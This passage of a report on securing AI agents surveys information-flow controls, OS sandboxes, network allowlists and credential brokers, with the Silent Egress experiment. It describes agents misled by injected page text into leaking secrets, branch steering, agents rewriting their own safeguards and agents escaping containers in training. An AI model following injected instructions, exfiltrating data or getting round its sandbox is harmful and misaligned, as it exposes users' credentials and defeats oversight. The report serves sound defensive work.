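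### Labels, policies and leaks

All of these guarantees depend on the application correctly identifying which text to trust. Most designs treat whatever the user submits as trusted, including text pasted from a stranger's page. Narisetty and colleagues also note that in the deployed form of FIDES, data counts as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Labelling everything as untrusted would not solve the problem, because the agent would then need approval for almost everything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a related problem called label explosion, in which data from many sources mixes until every item carries every label and the labels are no longer useful.

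Users also have to write the policies, a burden CaMeL's developers acknowledge. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, says he has trouble thinking through such policies himself. If the policies are too strict, the application constantly asks for approval, which brings back approval fatigue.

Some tasks require untrusted text to cause an action. A user might ask an agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. Whether the calendar changes then depends on what the sender wrote, and the usual solution is to ask the user again. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem in the field, because nobody has a principled account of which such tasks developers can secure.

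An attacker can also steer an agent without adding anything to its plan. If the plan branches on whether a page shows a certain button, a fake button can send the agent down the worse branch. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) did this to a version of CaMeL for graphical interfaces and succeeded in 87.8 per cent of cases. Limiting in advance what each branch could do reduced the success rate to zero.

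Private information can leak through a program's behaviour as well as its messages, which security researchers call a side channel. For example, if a program stops with an error only when a private value meets some condition, an outsider who can tell whether it stopped learns something about that value. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels in their own system. In Anderson's terms, a side channel is a path that bypasses the reference monitor.

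### Agents that run arbitrary commands

CaMeL and Progent work best with tools that do one predictable thing, such as sending an email. Like command filters, they have trouble with shell commands, because it can be hard to tell from a command's text what it will do. Coding agents depend on the shell, and a rule that simply allows or forbids it is too loose or too strict.

One response is to check code before it runs. In *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the model writes its actions in Scala, a programming language whose compiler can reject code that uses a tool or file outside the permitted set. If any part fails the check, none of it runs. LACUNA solved 76.0 per cent of 392 tasks on a benchmark of agent work, about the same as an ordinary agent, but this result doesn't measure its resistance to attack.

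Kim and colleagues built Flowsh, a shell for AI agents that tracks what each command does instead of predicting it. Flowsh runs the command in a sandbox and records which files it opens and which servers it contacts. It combines the labels of all these inputs into one label for the command. File changes go into a temporary layer until the command has finished and Flowsh has checked them against the policy. Flowsh checks each network request before it leaves, since nobody can take back data that a server has received.

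Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh on 19 prompt injection cases, and no attack succeeded, even when they let the attacker control everything the model wrote after the injection. They then compared it with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee safety. On office work, Flowsh needed about a sixth as many approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On a benchmark of command-line work, it needed less than a twentieth as many approvals per completed task, and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower. Its labels are still coarse. For example, everything from GitHub gets the same label, whoever wrote it.

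These results come from research prototypes, though some of the prototypes work with software that developers already use. Shi and colleagues ran Progent with the coding agent OpenHands and with OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, and attack success rates fell to around 1 per cent. Products have adopted parts of the approach too. Claude Code's auto mode keeps tool results away from the model that reviews actions, much as the dual-model pattern keeps untrusted text away from its privileged model, but the agent still reads those results and chooses the tool calls. OpenAI advises companies that policy controls must still work when agents are "mistaken or misaligned", which is close to the principle behind these designs.

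A monitor in the application can use information that the operating system and the network normally lack. For example, it can allow an email to the accountant's known address and block one to the address in the invoice, although both go through the same mail server. But because the monitor is in the application, a command that runs with the user's full rights might change or bypass it. Flowsh guards against this by confining each command in a sandbox, which depends on the operating system.

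## The case for limits set by the operating system

An operating system can confine an agent's commands regardless of what the application around the model does. It only has to refuse access to anything outside a fixed policy, so it does not need to recognise an injection or predict what a command will do. This especially suits coding agents, because they write and run new programs, and no application can know in advance everything such a program will do.

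### What happens after a command starts

The application receives each tool call before it runs, so it can inspect the command. If the application allows a command that runs a project's tests, the test program starts as a separate process, which can open files, contact servers and start more processes.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* makes the case for operating-system limits its central argument. The company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, explains that once an application passes control to a subprocess (a process that another process starts), it cannot see or control what the subprocess does. Attackers exploit this by using a permitted tool to reach a forbidden one. An operating-system rule covers every process in the sandbox, however it started.

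Zhong and colleagues found examples of this gap in 77 reports, where a rule on a built-in tool did not apply to the shell. The argument is weaker for an agent that has only a calendar and an email account, because its tools do not start new programs on the user's computer.

AgentWall, a recent attempt to close the gap from within the application, sits between an agent and its tools and compares each proposed call with a written policy (Aravind, 2026). It then allows the call, refuses it or asks the user, and records the decision. In a test of 14 tool calls, AgentWall made the expected decision on 13, in less than a millisecond each. In the other case, it refused a request to delete a temporary folder when it should have asked the user, because a rule protecting the whole disk also matched the start of the folder's path.

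These results show that the policy engine mostly works as intended, but they are very weak evidence of how well it stops attacks. A script submitted the calls directly, so the test included no agent and no attacker trying to disguise a harmful call.

Aravind presents AgentWall as an application-level control and does not claim that it replaces containers or virtual machines. It can make distinctions that an operating system cannot, such as blocking a database command that would have deleted a whole table. An operating system would only have detected data passing over a permitted connection. But if AgentWall allows a script to run, NVIDIA's argument applies, because AgentWall cannot check each file the script opens.

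### The model as an untrusted user

Pirch and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing an agent to an operating system. In their analogy, the model is a user and the application is the kernel, the part of an operating system that controls access to files and hardware. Tools are system calls, the requests programs make to the kernel. Skills are programs, and the context window is memory.

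An operating system should limit the harm from users' mistakes. If someone falls for a phishing email and runs malware, the system should still prevent that malware from reading another user's private files or changing the kernel. Pirch and colleagues apply the same principle to agents because they do not expect models to become reliably resistant to prompt injection in the foreseeable future, and they consider users' data too sensitive to depend on that resistance.

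On an ordinary computer, the processor prevents a user's program from altering the kernel. An agent's application usually has no such protection from the commands it starts. To act as a kernel, it needs the operating system's kernel to restrict those commands.

The kernel also cannot distinguish the agent from its owner while both use the same account. To treat the model as an untrusted user, the developer has to give the agent its own account or sandbox, with fewer rights than the owner.

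An operating system's kernel keeps the memory of different programs separate, but all of an agent's tools share one context window, and this problem has no ready solution. Pirch and colleagues found no deliberate attempt to prevent this sharing in the four OpenClaw-style agents they examined. A sandbox limits what a misled model can do, but it does not separate the tools' context or stop the model from being wrong about what the user wants.

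### How the kernel refuses a request

Suppose a planted instruction tells a coding agent to read a private login key stored outside the project it is working on.

1. Before the agent runs any command, a trusted program gives the kernel a policy. The policy allows access to the project folder and to the system's programming tools, and to nothing else.
2. The model follows the planted instruction and outputs a tool call. The application starts a process to carry it out, and the policy applies to that process and to any it starts.
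3. The process cannot read the disk directly, so it makes a system call asking the kernel to open the key file.
4. The kernel compares the file's path and the type of access with the policy.
5. The policy does not allow access to that path, so the kernel returns an error and none of the file's contents.
6. The application adds the error to the message list. The model may try a different command, but the kernel will check that one too.

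The attacker's text can influence which file the process requests in step 3, but it cannot affect step 4, because the kernel does not use the prompt and the policy was in place before the agent read the web page. The request therefore fails however persuasive the text is.

### The mechanisms on each system

Linux has several mechanisms that developers usually combine. Landlock limits which paths a process can access. Seccomp limits which system calls it can make, and Docker, a program for running containers, uses it to block about 44 of them by default. Namespaces give a process its own view of the file system, the network and the other running processes, so it can't reach anything outside that view. Containers rely on namespaces, and so does bubblewrap, a small sandboxing tool that Claude Code and Codex use on Linux.

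On macOS, a Seatbelt profile can restrict a process's file access and network connections. On Windows, an app running in an AppContainer can use only the capabilities it declares in advance.

| Mechanism | What it does | Shares the host's kernel? |
|---|---|---|
| Landlock (Linux) | Limits paths | Yes |
| Seccomp (Linux) | Limits system calls | Yes |
| Namespaces and ordinary containers (Linux) | Hide files, processes and networks | Yes |
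| Seatbelt (macOS) | Limits files and network connections | Yes |
| AppContainer (Windows) | Limits an app to declared capabilities | Yes |
| gVisor (Linux) | Handles most system calls in a separate program | Only to a limited extent |
| Virtual machine | Runs a complete system with its own kernel | No |

A sandbox that shares the computer's kernel relies on it to enforce the sandbox's rules, but the kernel also handles requests from the code inside. If the kernel has a bug, that code may be able to exploit it and take control of the whole computer. This is a particular concern with coding agents, because an attacker who misdirects one can have it run code written to exploit such a bug.

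gVisor reduces the risk by intercepting system calls and handling most of them itself. An attacker has to break gVisor first, and even then has only limited access to the real kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a bug there does not directly expose the host. The attacker needs another flaw, in the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machine) or in the code that imitates hardware for it. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* therefore cautions that virtual machines are not automatically more secure than gVisor.

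Stronger isolation can slow an agent down. According to Anthropic, gVisor has almost no effect on pure calculation, but work that constantly opens and closes files, as software builds often do, can run 10 to 200 times slower. Firecracker, a minimal type of virtual machine, can start in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 mebibytes of memory. NVIDIA says the overhead of virtualisation is often modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model.

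### Keeping the policy out of the agent's reach

If an agent could take over the component that decides which requests to allow, it could rewrite the rules. OpenShell, NVIDIA's system for running agents, puts that component outside the sandbox. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) explains how OpenShell's parts work together.

The user creates an agent through a control program called the gateway and supplies a policy and any credentials the agent may use. The gateway starts a supervisor, which applies the policy while the agent runs. Inside the sandbox, a small process called the broker starts the agent. The broker uses Landlock to limit the agent's file access, and seccomp to catch each attempt to use the network and pass it to the supervisor. If the policy allows the connection, the supervisor makes it for the agent. The sandbox has no other route to the network.

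Abdollahi and colleagues argue that this protection is only as strong as the barrier between the agent and its supervisor. In ordinary deployments, that barrier depends on the host's kernel or hypervisor. They point out that agents have already escaped from containers and virtual machines by exploiting bugs and configuration mistakes, including several cases OpenAI reported from its own training.

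Airlock runs the agent in one virtual machine and OpenShell's supervisor in another. The processor and its firmware isolate the two machines from each other and from the host. The agent's machine has no network card or disk of its own. It has one channel for network traffic and one for files, and both lead to the supervisor's machine, which checks and logs every request. Even if the agent gains control of its own machine, including the kernel, it still has to go through those channels.

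Airlock is designed for laptops, phones and servers, but it is a prototype that needs modified firmware for a recent security feature of Arm processors, and most people could not use it today. Abdollahi and colleagues measured its speed on a development board that only approximates the intended hardware. File access slowed by less than 15 per cent and network throughput fell by 51 to 70 per cent. They expect the slowdown to matter little for typical agent tasks. Airlock's protection depends on the supervisor's software having no exploitable bugs, and it does not detect the misuse of a service that the policy allows.

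### What NVIDIA recommends

NVIDIA's Red Team considers three controls mandatory for coding agents and recommends six more. The workspace is the folder containing the project the agent is working on.

| Control | Priority | Harm it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Block network access except to known destinations | Mandatory | Data theft, and remote control of the computer |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | Planting code that the computer later runs outside the sandbox |
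| Block writes to agent configuration files, wherever they are | Mandatory | Adding tools or automatic commands that run outside the sandbox |
| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Searching the computer for secrets and private work |
| Sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts | Recommended | Getting round the sandbox through a component it does not cover |
| Use a virtual machine or similar isolation | Recommended | Taking over the computer through a kernel bug |
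| Ask the user again for every exception | Recommended | An attacker reusing an earlier approval |
| Supply only the credentials a task needs | Recommended | Theft of unrelated passwords and keys |
| Regularly delete and recreate the sandbox | Recommended | Theft of secrets and code left over from earlier work |

Configuration files need their own rule because many are inside the workspace, where the agent can normally write. They can make the application start a tool server or run a command automatically after some event, and these servers and commands often run outside the sandbox. NVIDIA recommends a stricter rule than most products have, in which the application does not let users approve an agent's changes to these files, so users would have to edit them by hand. This would prevent attacks in which an agent rewrites its own safeguards.

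File and network limits also depend on each other. An agent that can read a login key and connect anywhere can send the key to an attacker. An agent with no network access but unlimited write access could change a program that has network access so that it sends the key. Anthropic gives the same reason for requiring both limits.

NVIDIA treats limits on reading files as less urgent, which makes sense only if the network limits hold. If they fail, every file the agent can read is at risk, so a user with valuable credentials on the same computer has good reason to treat read limits as mandatory too. NVIDIA based its list on the Red Team's experience and gives no figures for how many attacks each control stops.

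With these limits in place, NVIDIA considers lists of permitted and forbidden commands largely redundant, though still useful if the sandbox is misconfigured. Its guidance does not cover inaccurate or manipulated answers from the agent, which NVIDIA treats as the user's responsibility.

### An example policy for a coding agent

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in the software for an online shop. A policy based on NVIDIA's guidance could have five rules:

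- The agent can never read the folders that hold login keys and cloud credentials, or change files that the computer runs automatically. The user cannot approve an exception.
- It can read and change files in the project folder. The settings for the agent, the editor and the version-control system are read-only, and files containing passwords are unreadable.
- It can use the system's compilers and code libraries but cannot change them.
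- It can connect to the one site from which the project downloads its packages.
- Anything else fails unless the user approves that particular action, and the approval applies only once.

Codex can enforce much of this. OpenAI's *Permissions* includes an example profile that blocks reading across the whole disk, then allows the project folder and a minimal set of system tools.

Now suppose the bug report contains hidden instructions and the model follows them. It writes and runs a script that looks for login keys, but the kernel blocks access to the folder. The script then tries to loosen the agent's settings but fails because they are read-only. An attempt to send the shop's source code to a stranger's server also fails, because the server is not on the allowed list.

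Next, the script adds malicious code to one of the project's files, which the sandbox allows because the agent's job is to edit them. The code can do little while it runs in the sandbox, but if the developer later runs the project from an ordinary terminal, the code will have all the developer's permissions. OpenAI warns that build steps and other scripts carry this risk. The developer can reduce it by reviewing the agent's changes before running them, or by running the project in the same kind of sandbox.

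The five rules also apply to threats other than prompt injection. In a sandbox with these rules, the malicious code in the altered MemTensor packages could not have opened the folders where access keys are usually stored.

### What products confine by default

The protection people get depends largely on the default settings, since many users never change them. The table compares four products. The Windows entry describes the preview Microsoft documented in late 2025.

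| Product | Sandbox on by default? | What it covers | Default file access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | Shell commands and the processes they start | Reads almost the whole computer, writes to the project and a temporary folder |
| Codex on a local computer | Yes | Commands and the processes they start | Reads almost the whole computer, writes to the project and temporary folders |
| OpenShell | Yes, the agent starts inside it | The whole agent | Only the paths in the user's policy |
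| Windows agent workspace | No, an administrator must turn it on | Agents running in the workspace | Personal folders only with the user's permission |

#### Claude Code

As of October 2026, Anthropic still leaves Claude Code's sandbox off by default, so users who keep the default settings rely on the automatic reviewer, with no operating-system limit on the agent's commands.

The sandbox gives solid protection for shell commands when a user turns it on. Sandboxed commands cannot change the files from which Claude Code loads its settings, and no setting can exempt one of those files without turning off all file restrictions. Connections to new destinations need approval.

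However, Claude Code's own file and web tools work outside the sandbox, under the application's permission rules. Local tool servers and hooks (commands that run automatically after certain events) also run outside it, with the user's full access. Anthropic advises anyone who wants one boundary around everything to run all of Claude Code in a container or in the company's separate sandbox program.

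Two other defaults, both of which the user can change, favour convenience. If the sandbox cannot start, for instance because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. The user or the automatic reviewer normally has to approve the retry, but if the user has turned off permission checks, the command runs without review.

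#### Codex

Codex has stricter defaults. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs commands in a sandbox with no network access and with read-only access to the folders that hold version-control data and Codex's own settings. If the operating system cannot enforce a permission profile, Codex does not run the command. As with Claude Code, the sandbox does not cover tool servers or connections to outside apps, which have their own controls.

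Both products let commands read almost any file, including files that contain credentials. This is less dangerous in Codex, because a command that reads a password has no network connection to send it over. But the password may still enter the context window, and a misdirected model could pass it to a tool that works outside the sandbox, such as a connected email account.

Such a sandbox can be hard to build, as the example of Windows shows. When the engineer David Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had to choose between approving nearly every command and allowing everything. His *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* explains why the existing tools did not fit. AppContainer suits an app with known needs, but Codex has to run whatever tools a developer uses. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, is separate from the developer's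 real files and tools and unavailable on Home editions of Windows.

The team also considered Windows integrity levels, which enforce Biba's rule that a less trusted program cannot write to more trusted files. To let Codex edit a project, they would have had to mark the project's files as low integrity, which would also have let every other low-integrity program on the computer change them.

The first version used special permissions that worked well to limit where Codex could write, but its network limits were much weaker. They were settings that directed programs' traffic to a dead end, and a program could ignore them. Wiesen calls these limits "advisory" and judges them unfit to withstand hostile code.

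The current version runs commands under separate Windows accounts, one of which has a firewall rule that blocks all outgoing traffic. Windows allows a write only if both the account and a sandbox identity have permission. An administrator has to approve the setup. Codex also keeps a fallback that does not need this approval, but its network isolation is weaker.

#### Windows agent features

Microsoft has built the idea of the model as an untrusted user into Windows. In a preview that Microsoft (2025) announced in October, an agent gets its own standard account and a contained workspace, so Windows can give it different rights from its owner. The workspace runs in a separate Windows session, which Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* describes as more efficient than a full virtual machine for common tasks. Windows Latest (2025) reported in December that agents could not read a user's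 personal files unless the user agreed.

The feature was off by default, and turning it on enabled it for everyone who used the computer, according to *Enable or Disable Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11*. SecurityWeek noted that Microsoft advised people to use it only if they understood the security risks. The protection applies only to agents that use the workspace, so a program like OpenClaw, installed in the ordinary way, still runs with the rights of the person who installed it.

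Microsoft has since released a broader system, Execution Containers, which lets agents on Windows 11 run inside containers with a set policy. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reports that the system became generally available in October 2026. Microsoft planned to let companies manage the policies centrally soon afterwards. These containers also protect users only from agents whose developers have adopted them.

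### Claims that injection cannot bypass a sandbox

Some vendors describe this protection as complete. NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime enforces filesystem boundaries that prompt injection cannot bypass?* (2026) calls OpenShell's file limits "architecturally immune to prompt injection" on the grounds that Landlock works in the kernel, below the level at which the agent follows instructions, and that nobody can change the file rules while the sandbox is running.

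The claim is right in a narrow sense, because no text in a web page can change what the kernel allows. But an injection can make the agent run code, which could exploit a kernel bug. The sandbox shares its kernel, including Landlock, with the host, and NVIDIA's own Red Team recommends virtualisation because of such bugs. The claim also depends on the policy. If the user has given the agent write access to an important folder, an injection can destroy the folder's contents without bypassing any limit.

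Anthropic has become more cautious in describing its sandbox. In May 2026, its *Sandboxing* page said that even if an injection succeeded, "the sandbox ensures your system remains secure". The same page said that commands could read most of the computer by default, and warned that allowing access to a large site such as GitHub could let an attacker take data out. By October, Anthropic told users that sandboxing "reduces risk but is not a complete isolation boundary".

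To test these claims, the tester should assume that the injection has worked, take full control of the agent's commands, and try to reach something the policy forbids. Measuring the attack success rate, as in tests of a model, is not enough, because a low rate might only mean that the model ignored the injection and the sandbox had nothing to stop.

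## The case for limits on network traffic and credentials

Attackers can word an injection in many ways, and a misdirected agent can reach a private file by many routes, but stealing the file's contents requires a connection from the user's machine to somewhere the attacker can read. A rule on outgoing connections can block that step even if the injection goes undetected and the file the agent opened is never identified. This removes the third of Willison's conditions for data theft, which is often the easiest to give up because many agents need private files and outside text to do their work but have no reason to contact an unfamiliar server.

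Limits on sending data have to cover browsing too, because an agent can leak a password by requesting a web address that contains it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that websites commonly log the addresses requested from them.

Network limits also make it harder for injected code to download additional malware or receive commands from the attacker, but they don't stop it from deleting files.

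### How a default-deny proxy handles a request

A default-deny egress control blocks outbound connections to every destination that is not on an allowlist. Developers usually build one with a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of other programs. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes running the proxy outside the sandbox so the agent's commands can't alter it. When a coding agent runs a command that downloads a software package, for example, the proxy makes the connection only if the package's host is on the allowlist.

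1. The operating system closes every other way out. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox runs the command in a network namespace with no outside connection, Anthropic explains. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks every connection except the one to the proxy.
2. The command asks the proxy to connect it to a host by name, such as the site that distributes the package.
3. The proxy compares the name with its lists. In Codex, a rule that denies a host always overrides one that allows it, according to OpenAI. If no rule covers the host, the proxy refuses the connection or holds it while the application asks for approval.
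4. The proxy looks up the numerical address behind the name and checks that too. Claude Code's proxy refuses a name that leads only to local addresses, such as the user's own computer.
5. The proxy opens the connection and passes data in both directions. If the connection is encrypted, the proxy usually can't read the data, so its decision rests on the host's name.
6. If the site replies with a redirect to another host, the command has to ask for a new connection, and the proxy checks the new name in the same way.

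The list of allowed hosts is binding only if the operating system blocks other routes to the network, which the first Windows sandbox for Codex did not do. In Claude Code's sandbox, a program that does not use the proxy cannot connect at all. This also blocks some legitimate programs. Plain SSH (a tool for logging in to other computers) and most database drivers fail even when their host is on the list, and the user may have to run them outside the sandbox, with no network limits. Docker Sandboxes, which run each agent in its own small virtual machine, reduce this problem by also intercepting traffic from programs that have no proxy settings, according to Docker's *Isolation layers*.

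Name lookups need their own control because they can carry data out even when a firewall blocks the connection that follows. The query for a name can reach a server run by the domain's owner, so an attacker who owns the domain can read anything written into the name. Docker's sandboxes use an internal resolver that applies the network policy to lookups. Anthropic's stricter guidance for containers is to turn off the container's network entirely, so that lookups from inside fail and only a proxy on the host can reach other computers.

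The check on local addresses prevents an allowed domain name from resolving to the user's own computer and giving the agent access to a service that accepts any local connection without a password. Earlier versions of Claude Code connected to whatever address an allowed name resolved to.

OpenAI considers a list of well-known sites insufficient for its assistants, partly because of redirects, according to *How OpenAI prevents URL-based data exfiltration in ChatGPT AI agents*. Many reputable sites forward visitors to other addresses, so an agent can start at a trusted site and end up somewhere else. A filter that checks only the first address would miss the redirect, but a proxy that checks every connection would catch a redirect to an unlisted host. The proxy would not detect a permitted site fetching a page on the agent's behalf, because the site's own server makes that connection. Anthropic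 therefore advises users to make sure that an agent's account on a permitted site cannot trigger further requests.

### The Silent Egress experiment

In *Silent Egress*, published in February 2026, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay measured how often a misdirected agent sends data out and which defences stop it. They built the agent on Qwen2.5-7B, the 7-billion-parameter model that Narisetty and colleagues also tested, and ran everything on their own equipment.

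In every run, the user asked the agent to summarise a web page. The application automatically fetched the page and added its title, description and text to the context window, which already contained a secret such as an access key. The page also contained an instruction to send the secret to a server controlled by the researchers. They tried placing the instruction in the title, the description, the body and the text of links, with and without a chain of redirects. The instruction told the agent to send the secret in one request in half of the runs, and to split it into four pieces in the other half. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

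Data reached the researchers' server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1 per cent. In 95 per cent of those runs, the agent's final answer looked harmless. The agent never contacted the server in another 120 runs on clean pages.

Sending the secret in one request worked in 238 of 240 runs. Splitting it across requests worked in 185 of 240, probably because the small model had to follow longer instructions. An attacker might accept the lower rate to evade a filter that looks for a complete key in each request. A rule that restricts where requests can go blocks fragments as readily as whole keys.

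The harmless-looking answers are good evidence that a user cannot rely on the agent's replies to reveal a theft. A log of outgoing connections would have shown each theft.

Lan and colleagues then tested defences against the version of the attack that placed the instruction in the page's body and asked the agent to make a single request. The defences included a hardened prompt, which told the model never to follow instructions from web content, and delimiters that marked this content as untrusted data.

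| Defence (30 runs each) | Agent tried to send the secret | Secret reached the server |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Hardened prompt | 67% | 67% |
| Delimiters | 100% | 100% |
| Hardened prompt and delimiters | 57% | 57% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |

The hardened prompt helped, but the data still got out in 20 of 30 runs. With delimiters added, it got out in 17, too small a difference to show that the delimiters helped. With the allowlist, the model followed the injection every time and the filter blocked every request, so these runs did test the filter.

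However, the zero was almost certain in advance, because the filter refused every domain off the list and the attacker's server was on one of those domains. The result confirms that the filter worked as designed, but does not show that it would stop an attacker who chose the destination carefully. Lan and colleagues also report zero for filters that look for suspicious addresses or contents. Those results are harder to interpret because the model made fewer attempts under those filters, and the paper does not establish why.

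The 88.1 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often agents lose data in ordinary use. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their setup favoured the attacker. The secret was already in the agent's context, so the agent did not have to find or open a private file, and it had only a minimal system prompt. Narisetty and colleagues' attacks on the same model, also without a defence, succeeded only about a quarter of the time.

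However, the attacks were simple and fixed, so a skilled attacker might do better. Lan and colleagues also suggest that larger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably, but they did not test any. Ye and colleagues found that crude attacks rarely worked on the larger OpenAI models they tested, which contradicts this suggestion, but their results for more sophisticated attacks do not contradict it.

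### What an allowlist adds to a resistant model

Of 100 attacks like those in the defence test, about 57 would get past an agent with both the hardened prompt and the delimiters. The allowlist would then stop any that try to send the secret to an unlisted host, but not those that use a permitted one.

If p is the share of attacks that get past the model and q is the share of those that use a permitted host, the share that succeeds is p × q. With p at 0.57 and q at 0.2, about 11 of the 100 attacks would succeed. A more resistant model lowers p, and a shorter allowlist tends to lower q. An attacker who learns what is on the list will aim for a permitted host, which pushes q towards 1 and leaves protection dependent on the other defences.

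Anthropic acknowledges that any sandbox that allows outgoing traffic can still leak whatever the agent can read. The best allowlist is therefore short and leaves out sites where strangers can receive what the agent posts. Such a list is possible for a coding agent that downloads packages from one site. The case for an allowlist is much weaker for a research assistant, which can't be restricted to a short list because it has to follow links across the web.

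### Keys the agent never holds

An agent often needs credentials, such as a key for its model provider or for the site that hosts a project's code. If a key is in a file or setting that the agent's commands can read, injected code can read it too. A stolen key may work from any computer until its owner cancels it.

A credential broker avoids this by keeping the key outside the sandbox and adding it to requests on their way out. LangChain's *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes* argues that an agent needs "the effect of the credential", not the credential itself. LangChain sells tools for building agents, but the distinction is sound regardless. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a broker that works roughly as follows.

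1. The user stores the key on the host computer, normally in the operating system's own password store. A rule ties the key to the domains that may receive it.
2. The sandbox receives a placeholder, a string that stands in for the key but is worthless elsewhere.
3. A program in the sandbox sends an encrypted request to the service. Any key it includes is only the placeholder.
4. The proxy on the host checks the destination against the network policy and the key's own list of domains. If both allow it, the proxy writes the real key into the request.
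5. The service receives an ordinary authenticated request, and the proxy passes the reply back to the sandbox.

If an injection makes the agent send its key to an attacker's server, the attacker gets at most the placeholder. The malicious code in the altered MemTensor packages would have found only placeholders in such a sandbox, unless the user had left real keys in a readable folder. Docker warns that its option for protecting a project from changes still leaves password files in the project readable.

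A service can also return the key by accident, such as in an error message that repeats the request. For some types of key, Docker's proxy searches the reply and masks any copy it recognises, including copies in several common encodings. It can miss a key that the service has split or transformed.

To insert a key into an encrypted request, the proxy has to decrypt and re-encrypt it, so programs in the sandbox must trust the proxy's certificate. This makes the proxy a more valuable target, since it can read the traffic and use the keys. In Claude Code, the decryption feature is experimental. If the user sets up a placeholder without turning on decryption, the placeholder reaches the service unchanged and the login fails, but the key stays safe. Anthropic also describes an alternative that doesn't require decryption, in which the agent sends a command to a tool outside the sandbox and that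 tool makes the authenticated request.

Some services require more than substituting the real key. Requests to Amazon's cloud carry a signature calculated from the key and the request's contents, so Claude Code's proxy has to calculate a new signature with the real key. It can do this for ordinary requests but not for some others, such as streaming uploads.

A broker prevents theft of the key but not misuse of it. In Docker's sandbox, for example, the private SSH key stays on the host, but any process in the sandbox can have the host sign data with it, and this service is on by default. A misdirected agent could therefore still log in to a server if the network policy allowed the connection. The broker is a potential confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it adds the user's authority to a request without verifying who initiated it.

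Someone who steals a key can use it anywhere, perhaps for months. With a broker, the attacker can use the key only from inside the sandbox and only on permitted hosts, and the proxy can log every request. The user can limit the harm further by supplying a key with few rights, such as one that can read a project's code but not change it.

### Products that restrict connections by rule

Like OpenShell, other products for local agents restrict connections by policy, but their defaults differ. The table describes them as of October to December 2026, except for the entry on Codex's simple switch, which comes from a guide published in June, *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026).

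| Product | Default for the agent's commands | How the user can widen access | What the rules don't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with its sandbox on | No host allowed until someone approves it | Approve hosts one at a time or list them in advance | The built-in web tools and local tool servers |
| Codex | No network access | List permitted domains, or use a simple switch that allows every host | Tool servers and connected apps |
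| Docker Sandboxes | Only hosts that the policy allows | Add rules for particular hosts | Local tool servers that run on the host |

The details in the third column can undo the protection in the second. Codex's simple switch provides no filtering by domain. With permission checks turned off, Claude Code's sandbox allows any host unless a stricter setting or a rule against that host blocks it. Defaults also change. In March 2026, Docker's *Network policies* described a default that allowed the whole public internet and blocked only local and private addresses. Docker has since reversed this and now describes its policy as deny-by-default.

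Asking the user about each new host brings back approval fatigue. Lan and colleagues add that most users cannot judge such a request, because an injection can describe it as a routine connection check. Claude Code's auto mode instead has Claude list the hosts a command needs, and the automatic reviewer considers the list and the command together. Access to an approved host lasts only while that command runs, rather than for the whole session. However, if an injection has misdirected the model, the reviewer sees a list written by that misdirected model.

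Human attention is better spent on widening the policy deliberately. OpenAI does not give its own Codex agents open-ended network access, according to its *Running Codex safely*. Its policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Developers at the University of Cambridge start with everything blocked and add the domains each project needs, according to the university's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI*. When a request fails, they check a log for the reason before deciding whether to allow it. They call this arrangement experimental and give no figures on attacks.

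### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI applies the same principle to its hosted assistant. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announced an optional setting for organisations in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. Lockdown Mode limits or turns off features that could carry data out of a conversation. In this mode, ChatGPT can browse only pages that OpenAI has already cached, so no live request leaves the company's network. The mode also turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads for analysis, and stops ChatGPT from retrieving images from the web.

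OpenAI calls these limits deterministic, meaning they do not depend on a model noticing an attack. Willison (2026), who has criticised many weaker defences, wrote that the mode "looks really good to me". The mode removes his third condition for data theft and leaves the other two mostly in place.

According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, an injection in a cached page or uploaded file can still make an answer wrong despite the protection, and data could still leak through connected apps or newly discovered techniques. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported in November that OpenAI had already had to patch one way around it.

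For connected apps, OpenAI advises administrators to consider who can see the result of each action. Reading from a trusted app is less likely to send data out, though it may give the assistant private information that an attacker wants. Writing is riskier, and OpenAI recommends against it unless the administrator is confident that no attacker can see the result. The same test is useful for a local agent, which may be allowed to connect to both a private calendar and a public code repository. Strangers can read a comment it posts in the repository but not a note it adds to the calendar.

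ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode does not affect Codex's network access, so anyone who turns it on has to set network limits for a local coding agent separately.

OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes Safe Url, the company's check for people who need live browsing. Safe Url tries to detect when a request would send a third party something the assistant learned in the conversation. The application then shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to try another way. Because Safe Url considers the data as well as the destination, it could catch some leaks that an allowlist would permit. But it has to recognise the data first, so it is less certain to stop a leak than closing the connection.

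### Cisco's argument for network controls

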